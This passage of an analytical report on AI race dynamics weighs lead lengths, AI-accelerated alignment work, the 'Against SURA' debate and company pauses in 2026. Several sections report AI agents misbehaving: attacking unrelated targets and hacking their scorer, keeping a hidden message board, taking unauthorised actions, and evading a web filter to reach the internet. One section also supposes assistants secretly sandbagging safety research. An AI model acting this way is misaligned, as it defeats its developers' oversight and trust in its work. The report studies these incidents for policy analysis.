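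The gap between American companies is smaller. On the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI and Anthropic follow nearly the same trajectory. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic is improving faster, at 25 points a year against OpenAI's 14, but Anthropic's rate depends partly on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and falls to 18 without it. These comparisons cover only released models, and Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before its release. Six weeks is a large part of any lead one American company is likely to have over another.

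### How rivals shorten a lead

Theft can quickly end a lead. If Cedar copies the file that holds Alder's finished model, it has Alder's capability as soon as it can run the file, however many months Alder spent on training. The risk of theft is greater if Alder uses its lead late, because it then keeps a valuable file on its servers for months while it studies the model. If Cedar steals only the training methods, it still has to get the chips and do the training, so Alder keeps some of its lead.

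Publication is harder to avoid, because Alder wants Birch and Cedar to use its safety techniques. Their systems could also cause a catastrophe. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful, and a rival may adopt it for that reason alone. Keeping everything secret would protect Alder's lead but leave its rivals' systems as dangerous as before.

Rivals can imitate a model without having its file. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and scaling01 notes that using the stronger model to judge the weaker one's answers can also count. Chinese companies' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American companies' since about the autumn of 2025, although the Americans have more compute. Distillation may be part of the reason, but scaling01 also points out that catching up is easier when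 somebody else has shown the direction, that developers can train towards popular tests, and that picking out the two fastest-rising Chinese companies for comparison will make China look fast. Nobody has shown how many months distillation saves. Alder could cut it off by keeping its best model in-house during the pause, but it would lose the revenue from that model.

### A six-month lead

Suppose Alder has a six-month lead over Birch and keeps two months in reserve, leaving four months for alignment work. Let N be the number of years the remaining work would take human researchers without AI help. If AI assistance makes all of this work m times faster, it takes N/m years. Four months is a third of a year, so Alder finishes in time if m is at least 3N. It needs a speedup of 3 for one year of work, 15 for five years and 30 for ten.

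Some of the work won't speed up, however. A long training run takes as long as the chips need, and a person who has to understand a result before trusting it reads at human speed. If f is the share of the work that stays at the old pace, the time needed is

T = N × (f + (1 − f)/m).

Each cell below shows the months needed, first if all the work speeds up (f = 0) and then if a tenth of it does not (f = 0.1).

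| Speedup (m) | One year of work | Five years of work | Ten years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 / 6.6 | 30 / 33 | 60 / 66 |
| 10 | 1.2 / 2.3 | 6 / 11.4 | 12 / 22.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 / 1.6 | 2 / 7.8 | 4 / 15.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 6.5 | 1.2 / 13.1 |

At a speedup of ten, Alder can do a year of safety work with time left in its lead. If a tenth of the work stays at human pace, Alder can't fit five years of work into its lead however fast the rest goes, because that tenth alone takes six months.

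The speedup matters more than the length of the lead. A twelve-month lead would let Alder do two and a half times as much safety work, because it would have ten months for the work instead of four. Using up the reserve instead would let it do one and a half times as much. Raising the speedup from 2 to 30 would let it do fifteen times as much, provided that all of the work speeds up. At very high speedups, the amount Alder can do depends almost entirely on f, the share of the work that stays at human pace. With a speedup of 100, five years of work fit into four months only if f is less than 6 percent, and ten years fit only if f is less than 2.4 percent.

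A shorter lead does sharply reduce the time Alder has for safety work, though, because the reserve stays the same size. Birch may have AI systems like the ones that help Alder's safety team, and may use them to build better models. If Birch's research runs at double speed while Alder is stopped, the six-month lead lasts only three months, and Alder has one month for safety work instead of four.

The closest measured speedup is the rough doubling that METR found at Anthropic. That doubling was in work to make models more capable, and alignment research may be harder to speed up because success is often harder to define. If the same doubling applied, Alder could do eight months of work in its four months, which is too little even for the one-year case. Using up the lead on safety work therefore relies on much better assistants than the ones METR measured.

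Kokotajlo thinks a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking at 100 times human speed, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years. If their research sped up as much as their thinking, each would do 300 years of human research in three years. So either he thinks the problem is enormous, or he expects much of the work to wait for something other than thinking, and in either case four months would be too short.

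### Can AI systems do the work?

AI agents already finish many short research tasks without help, but Alder would also have to trust what they produced. Amodei writes that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that scored their work. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

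An assistant that pursues a high score rather than a sound result could give Alder safety research that only looks finished. A misaligned assistant might also secretly do worse work than it could.

Suppose Alder's assistants quietly did a third less safety work than they could. That would cut a speedup from 30-fold to 20-fold, which wouldn't ruin the plan. The larger problem is that Alder wouldn't know which results to trust, so its own people would have to check more of them. If checking keeps a fifth of the work at human pace, one year of work takes at least 2.4 months and five years of work takes at least a year, however fast the AI systems are.

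Alder could test its assistants on tasks whose answers it already knows. But the hard part of alignment research is often judging whether an idea would work on a system nobody has built yet, and an assistant that held back on those judgments would be much harder to catch. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous".

### Would a year or two be enough?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He thinks current models can teach developers a great deal about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. In November he added, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down.

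Lifland answered on December 1 that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI help.

Amodei and Lifland are partly talking about different targets. In an invented case where the risk of catastrophe starts at 40 percent and each year of work halves it, two years would bring it down to 10 percent, a great reduction, but getting it below 1 percent would take six. Amodei's September claim and Lifland's could both be true in that case, and the dispute would then be about how much risk is acceptable. But getting the risk down to Amodei's "very small" would take a longer slowdown or much faster progress.

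They also differ on how much developers can learn from failures they can see. OpenAI could study the Hugging Face break-in because it knew about it. Kokotajlo worries about hidden misalignment, which leaves developers with no quick way to tell whether a repair has worked. If Alder had to retrain three times, at two months each, it would use up its whole six-month lead, including the reserve.

This is a good argument against relying on a few months, but it doesn't show that the answer is ten years rather than two. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Amodei are all giving their judgment of an unsolved problem. Mowshowitz, who sides with the critics of racing, says he is unsure whether alignment under race conditions is nearly hopeless, or difficult but very doable.

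On any of these views, the leads measured in 2026 are too short. The year or two Amodei wants is longer than the United States' lead over China, which most of the better estimates put at four to eleven months, and much longer than any gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. He hopes to get that time through coordination, first between companies and then between governments, so that nobody has to give up a lead. Among other measures, he proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. In Lifland's modelling, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

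## Should a careful company stop alone or stay in front?

When Anthropic argued in June 2026 that rivals would simply race ahead if only one company stopped, it also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). Written out, the case for staying in front has three premises:

1. If the careful company stops, somebody else will build superintelligence anyway.
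2. The careful company would build it more safely than the next company in line.
3. A company at the frontier has influence over rules, talent and safety research, and it would lose that influence by stopping.

If all three are true, a careful company can think the work is dangerous and still believe that stopping would make things worse.

### Testing the premises

If a careful company, call it Alder, stopped alone, somebody else would almost certainly carry on for the next year or two, because the gaps between the leading American companies are short and Chinese developers are only months behind them. Predicting the same over a longer period means assuming that nothing Alder does will change what rivals and governments do, and supporters of a lone stop reject that assumption.

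The claim that Alder is safer than its rivals usually comes from Alder itself. Similar reasoning has brought new companies into the race. OpenAI's founders worried about Google controlling advanced AI, and former OpenAI employees who worried about safety founded Anthropic. Each company added a competitor, whatever good it has done.

Even if Alder is more careful, its care may not change the outcome. If aligning a superintelligence mostly takes a large number of capable AI assistants, Birch will probably manage it too, since its executives don't want to lose control of their system either. If the problem is far too hard for anybody to solve in a few months, Alder will fail as well. Alder's care matters when the problem is too hard for a careless company but not for a careful one, and nobody knows how likely that is.

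Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic reason to want a careful company in front. Monitoring a model closely during training costs money, and delaying when something looks risky costs time, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused, he expects the trailing companies to catch up and the industry to take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.)

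The 2013 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman only partly supports him. In the earlier example with full knowledge, Alder's lead of 0.2 over Birch left an 80 percent risk of disaster. If Cedar joins the race with a capability of 0.6 to Birch's 0.7, Alder's withdrawal leaves Birch only 0.1 ahead, and the risk rises to 90 percent. But if Cedar's capability is 0.2, Birch can adopt a safety level of 0.5 without falling behind after Alder withdraws, and the risk falls to 50 percent. So the effect of Alder's withdrawal depends on how close its remaining rivals are to each other.

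The best recent evidence that a place at the frontier brings influence is the response to Amodei's essay calling for slower development, published on 12 September 2026. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). It's hard to imagine them responding this way to the head of a company that had left the race two years earlier.

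Influence only helps if the company uses it, though, and slowing down reduces it. David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposes a slowdown, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the announcements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies. Sacks had his own reasons for saying so, but many voters could draw the same conclusion.

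Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that safe development requires progress in safety research, the ability to evaluate risks, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. (He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) Being at the frontier clearly helps a company with research and evaluation, but it helps much less with restraint if the company stays there by never holding back.

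### What a lone stop could achieve

The main hope is that a stop would shock people into acting. *A frontier AI company should shut down* describes a hypothetical company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announcing that its product is horribly dangerous, that nobody knows how to make it safe, and that it is closing. Governments would have to take this more seriously than another open letter, because no company would give up its business just for publicity.

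A milder version would be a three-month pause in which Alder stops making its models more capable, moves the staff who did that work to safety research, lets outsiders check both, and asks its rivals to join. Altman and Hassabis have both said, in effect, that they would stop if others did, so journalists, employees and politicians could ask them why they had not. Most laggards would gain little in three months, although Alder's lead over Birch is likely to be shorter than that.

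A company can get attention by holding back a model. When Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, responded by calling for a national AI safety institute.

However, Mythos posed a specific danger that outsiders could check. Banks with large security budgets could tell the US Treasury that the model's hacking ability was real. If Alder paused over a general fear of losing control, officials would have nothing to test and might attribute the pause to arrogance or marketing. If Alder then resumed after three months with little to show for it, people would be less likely to believe its next warning. Some opponents of pausing now therefore want the company to wait until more researchers at rival companies share its fears. The risk of waiting is that the first unmistakable evidence could be an irreversible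 disaster. A company in Alder's position would do best to stop over a documented incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in, because outsiders could then examine the reason.

A stop could also slow the followers down. If Alder stops with a two-month lead over Birch, nobody passes Alder's current level for two months. If half of Birch's speed comes from copying Alder's methods and training on its models' answers, the stop would halve that speed, and Birch would need four months. The delay is short, but it doesn't depend on anyone else agreeing to slow down.

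It is less clear whether staff and investors would accept a pause. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose seems to have helped its business more than it hurt, which suggests that customers can reward a costly stand. But a long pause would make a company's models worse than its competitors', which the refusal did not do. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down tomorrow, the company and its backer Microsoft would resist and might replace him. Investors' power is also a problem for the strategy of staying in front, because they could replace a chief executive who kept the lead for years and then tried to use it for safety work, when the product would be worth far more.

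Some people also fear that a pause would never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum, that investors scare easily, and that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little funding. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. The fear of a permanent pause applies mostly to a global one, because if Alder stopped alone, investors could move their money to Birch.

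The moral case for stopping doesn't depend on these effects. Mowshowitz holds that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, and that anyone who does it needs an extremely good reason. On this view, Alder's staff should refuse to take part even if Birch will carry on, much as a doctor should refuse to help with torture even if another doctor would. But if Alder's refusal made catastrophe more likely, it would endanger everyone else, so most people will also want to know the consequences.

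### The argument of "Against SURA"

The fullest case against a lone stop is Alexander (2026), *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that stopping is the only ethical course, with no plan for what happens if the race goes on. He attributes three demands to its supporters:

- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect others to keep racing.
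- Employees who take it seriously should quit these companies, even if they work on alignment and think their employer is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to continue.

Alexander sorts the alternatives into two groups, which he labels with letters from *AI 2040* but defines more broadly. His Plan A covers every effort to get a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades. People could use the time to solve alignment, make humans more intelligent, or make the pause permanent. His Plan C is for a world where those efforts fail. The careful companies would use their lead late, as described earlier, and pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company lasts. He calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better in that situation.

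Until about 2023, he writes, people who worked on AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT drew the public's attention, these people put more effort into Plan A, which he considers right. He now thinks they have shifted too far toward it. Newcomers either don't know that Plan C was a serious option or suspect that it is a trick to speed AI up, and some veterans scorn it.

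Alexander's central claim is that if careful companies stop and their alignment researchers quit, Plan C is no longer available, and the chance of a global pause rises by an "infinitesimal" amount or not at all. Plan C requires careful companies that are ahead, willing to use up their lead, and well staffed with those researchers. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander even suspects that SURA makes a global pause less likely.

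Stopping alone could make a global pause more likely but a good outcome less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening and would certainly end well. If it doesn't happen, Plan C works 30 percent of the time. The overall chance of a good outcome is 10 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 90, or 37 percent. Now suppose the careful companies stop, which raises the chance of a global pause to 12 percent but cuts the chance of success without one to 10 percent. The overall chance falls to about 21 percent. To break even, stopping would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to 30 percent.

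According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks some combination of four beliefs could justify SURA: alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause. Alexander also thinks SURA has become the consensus among people who worry about AI, but an older informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with such people, suggests otherwise. Only 13 percent wanted a pause even if it was unilateral, according to *AI 132 Part 2: Actively Making It Worse*.

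### The replies

Irving replies that Alexander is attacking a weak version of the idea, and that Alexander admits this deep into his own post. Few supporters of a lone pause want a company to fire everybody and shut down. Irving proposes a temporary pause that ends if nobody else pauses. It could cover only frontier training runs, or smaller capability experiments as well. Plan C would still be possible in a weaker form, because the company would keep its researchers, revenue and models.

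Irving adds that stopping alone is simple to administer. Companies negotiating a joint pause have to agree on what counts as capability research, even though they organise their work differently. A single company can define the pause by its own teams and projects, then adjust the definition as others join.

Mowshowitz agrees that Plan C matters, and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he thinks Plans A and C conflict less than Alexander suggests. Alexander links Plan A to public awareness, informed politicians and verification technology, and Plan C to convinced companies with strong alignment teams. Mowshowitz thinks all of these help both plans. In his view, the world as a whole should prepare for both, but not every person or group has to. He thinks extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but expects reasonable ones to help it. He also believes that people who resign while raising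 the alarm have an effect, contrary to what Alexander suggests.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on principle. In the 2010s Alexander praised "asymmetric" weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, over "symmetric" ones such as violence, which work equally well for anybody. Racing to build superintelligence first is symmetric, because any company or country can decide that it is the good one and speed up. Buterin concludes that Plan C amounts in practice to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the race.

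A company following Plan C would stop at the end, unlike a nationalistic one. Until then, outsiders can't tell the two apart because both are going as fast as they can. So rivals have no reason to relax when a company says it intends to stop later.

Alexander answered with analogies, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace offers different analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first and promises to restore democracy afterwards. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts to build a doomsday device because a rival is building one and the safety company's people are more upstanding.

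The two sets of analogies differ on whether the careful party's own project could cause the disaster. Ukraine's army can't destroy Ukraine by winning, but Alder's superintelligence could kill everybody even if Alder won the race and meant well. Pace's examples are closer to Alder's case in this respect. The Mexican one is still a poor guide for Alder, because it is about what a government should do, and a government can arrest both groups, while Alder can stop only itself.

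### Pledges and pauses with conditions

Instead of stopping for good or staying in front, a company can promise to stop if others do. In Anthropic's version, a real pause would need several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

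A company risks little by pledging to stop only if others do, because it never has to stop alone, but for the same reason the pledge may achieve nothing. If Alder and Birch each promise to stop when the other does, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. Lifland quotes Amodei making a different conditional promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders can't check that condition, because it depends on what the company believes.

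Alder's pledge would be better if it named the companies that have to sign, the work that would stop, the evidence Alder would accept and the date the pause would begin. For example, Alder might promise to halt large training runs for 90 days once two of three named rivals have signed and admitted inspectors. Then no company has to stop first, and a rival that refuses to sign has to explain why.

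Alexander treats conditional promises as easier to get than unconditional ones because they commit a company to less. Irving disagrees, because keeping a conditional promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals, while an order to stop is simpler to carry out.

Alder could also stop first and resume if nobody follows. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the loss from slowing alone was about an eleventh of the gain from slowing together, so slowing first is worthwhile if the chance that the rival follows is above about 8 percent. The example covers only profits and a very small lead, so the 8 percent figure is not an estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic. But it shows that a temporary slowdown can be worth trying even when the rival probably won't follow.

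Lifland recommends the same order for the United States. It should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It should resume only if China seems determined to race regardless. A government has an advantage over Alder because it can stop Birch as well.

### A joint pause among careful companies

The joint pause in Alexander's Plan C gives the careful companies more time than any of them has alone. Alder leads Birch by two months and keeps two months in reserve, so on its own it has no time to spend on safety. If Birch agrees to stop when it reaches Alder's level, the next rival is Cedar, which is eight months behind Alder. Alder can then hold at that level for six months and still have two in reserve.

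However, the pause lasts only until the first outsider catches up. Suppose a third American company, Elm, is three months behind Alder and refuses to join. Alder and Birch then have a joint lead of three months, or one month after subtracting the reserve, so this single holdout shortens their pause by five months.

A broad pause looks more plausible after the heads of four leading American companies endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. But Berkowitz notes that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant, and that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei himself wrote that slowing down by more than the American lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

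Plan C also leaves the joint pause until the end, when the companies would be close to building the most valuable technology ever and would have the most to gain by cheating. A short joint pause earlier would test whether they can agree on definitions and check one another while mistakes would still do little harm.

### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a different trigger. Companies would pause when tests found a dangerous capability, however long their leads were. The scheme has five steps:

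1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and stops releasing them. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
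4. The first developer contains the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

If Alder finds that a new model can break into well-defended power companies, Birch pauses its comparable model too under this scheme, so Alder doesn't lose its lead by reporting the problem. A lone warning can otherwise encourage rivals to speed up, as it did in Ding's model.

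Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the others, developers sign an agreement, developers hire the same auditor and all pause if any model fails, or the law requires developers to test and pause. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the paper, 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is less of a consensus than it sounds, because experts who agree with that statement could still disagree about which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous. Alaga and Schuett do not specify the danger thresholds or which models count as similar.

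They name antitrust law as a particular obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. Two companies that agree to withhold their next models are limiting output, even if they do it for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous work. Companies that break the law can face criminal penalties and have to pay three times the damage they caused.

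The law applies to agreements, so it is lawful for Alder to stop alone and for Birch to decide independently to follow. Alder would need to be careful even about publicly offering to stop if Birch does, because the Federal Trade Commission has pursued companies for inviting competitors to collude.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third-party auditor could avoid some of these concerns. The auditor would contract separately with each developer and notify them all when a model failed, so the developers would not have to deal with one another. That might not be enough, because a court can treat the separate contracts as a single agreement if each company signs only because it knows the others are signing. The companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge their plan, but the surest solution is for Congress to permit or require the pause. A joint pause by companies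 may therefore need government help, though less than a treaty would.

### When each argument succeeds

The arithmetic from Alexander's trade also shows what each side has to believe. Every row below assumes that a global pause would certainly end well and has a 10 percent chance of happening if Alder stays in the race. The middle columns give the chance of a good outcome without a global pause. If Alder stops, the chance of a global pause must reach the figure in the last column for stopping to break even.

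| Situation | Good outcome if Alder stays | Good outcome if Alder stops | Chance of a global pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder is much safer than its rivals | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| The same, but Alder has only an even chance of finishing first | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Rivals are nearly as safe as Alder | 30% | 25% | 16% |
| Alignment is very hard for everyone | 5% | 2% | 13% |
| Alignment is manageable, but care helps a lot | 80% | 60% | 55% |

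Staying in front is better when alignment is manageable, Alder is much more careful than the next company and likely to finish first, and it is willing and able to use its lead to slow down when the time comes. Stopping alone is better when alignment is so hard that even Alder would probably fail, or when the next company is about as careful. In either case, a modest increase in the chance of a global pause is enough to justify stopping. If stopping doesn't affect that chance, the only arguments left for it are the moral one and the short delay.

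No leading developer has ever stopped indefinitely while its rivals carried on, so there is no precedent for estimating the political effect. That uncertainty favours a limited pause, because the company gives up less if the pause fails. A company that can resume after three months loses only part of its fallback, so it is closer to the 16 percent row than the 30 percent row.

Alexander's argument is also weaker for a single company than for all the careful companies at once. If Birch is careful too, it can still carry out Plan C after Alder stops. If Birch is careless and two months behind, Alder gives up only a two-month fallback by stopping. The loss is large if Alder has a long lead over a careless rival or if every careful company stops for good. No American company seemed to have a long lead over its domestic competitors in 2026. If every careful company stops, they have already made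 the joint pause that Alexander wants, and the remaining dispute is whether they should ever resume without a global agreement.

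## What have the leading companies promised and done?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in 2026, years after promising to stop under certain conditions. Such a promise is most useful when outsiders can tell whether its conditions have been met and whether the company is keeping it.

### Promises before 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, provided that the project shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said the promise might apply, for example, if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

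If OpenAI kept this promise, it and its rival would work as one team, and neither would need to cut corners to beat the other. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is, so nobody else can show that OpenAI must now keep the promise. The promise also doesn't apply when OpenAI is ahead. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, its leaders openly invoked the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and it kept competing with Anthropic and Google.

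In September 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as the first policy of its kind. The policy sorted Anthropic's models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be, and each level required certain safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if it became able to train a model before it had the safeguards for that model's level. Anthropic tested its models and judged the results itself.

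Anthropic later weakened the promise. In October 2024 it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic explained in the new version that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". That may well be true, and it is the main premise of the case for keeping the lead. But companies need a rule about pausing mostly because rivals tempt them to carry on, so a rule they can drop when rivals carry on doesn't do much.

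OpenAI left a similar commitment in place in its Preparedness Framework, a policy dating from 2023. The framework required OpenAI to stop developing any model that reached the "Critical" level of danger until the company had worked out better safeguards.

### The staff statement

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Its offer to join a verified pause required no sacrifice while no such pause existed.

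On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

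The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause later with support from a third party, not a pause now. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. This is an odd position for a chief executive like Amodei, who could delay Anthropic's next model at any time and did so four months later.

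*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the statement with the training pauses that followed. The statement may have contributed, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. But OpenAI began restricting its research models immediately after the break-in, so the statement can't be the whole explanation.

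### Four slowdowns

Between August and November, the two companies announced four slowdowns.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| About 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks |
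| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent that reached the live internet | Until 1 October |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks |

A company that pauses only after incidents depends on someone noticing them. OpenAI's August pause was a response to a break-in that Hugging Face had detected and contained days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also spent months leaving each other notes on a message board that the company's staff didn't know about.

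OpenAI slowed down in stages, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then allowed jobs back one at a time. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes that conclusion to internal tests and expert assessments from the preceding days.

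OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. OpenAI and Anthropic both named this kind of training as a source of their agents' misbehaviour, so it was the right kind to pause. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

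### What the August pause cost

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but outsiders don't know the total. Experts told Forlini that investigating the break-in probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing, which is separate from the cost of the pause.

The new monitoring may cause a longer delay than the two lost weeks. OpenAI now uses automated systems to check what its advanced models do in training, and it estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the compute used to run those models. If Alder had a fixed number of chips and needed all of them for work monitored this way, it would get a sixth less done, the equivalent of losing two months a year. OpenAI's real loss is smaller, because it doesn't monitor all its computing this way.

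OpenAI's pause is hard to see in its products. The company released Astra about four weeks after saying that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in the model. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A training pause frees chips, and a company this short of them can use some to serve paying customers, which makes pausing cheaper.

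### What Anthropic did meanwhile

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

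Both statements can be true, because a company may pause when its own rules don't require it. The two pauses probably overlapped, in which case OpenAI and Anthropic were both paused for part of the summer without having announced it. They got little of the benefit of a joint slowdown, because a pause can't reassure a rival that only learns of it afterwards.

The written policies were also a poor guide to what the companies would do. Anthropic paused even though it had dropped its pledge to do so. OpenAI followed its pledge, but announced at the same time that it was rewriting the document that contained it.

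Both companies brought in METR to review their incidents, but the public still has to rely on the companies' own accounts of what they paused and for how long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more positive. She argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard, and that OpenAI's pause could be a guide. Her approach makes sense if a company can tell when it has met the standard. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, expects the length of such pauses to depend partly on market pressure and partly on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. He also thinks that OpenAI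 would have lost more researchers if it hadn't paused.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent on a training task was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter that blocked internet addresses and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI had written beforehand that it was relying on the model being unable to reach the live internet, and on monitoring to catch any attempt that succeeded. When the filter failed, OpenAI knew that its argument for running the training safely no longer held.

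OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the halt to its other most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The wider halt was probably shorter, because *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision to extend it on or just after 25 September. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. No rival is known to have stopped alongside it.

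On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal to build towards. Its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These controls should make the next pause quicker to carry out, but OpenAI still decides when to order one.

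### Amodei's three steps

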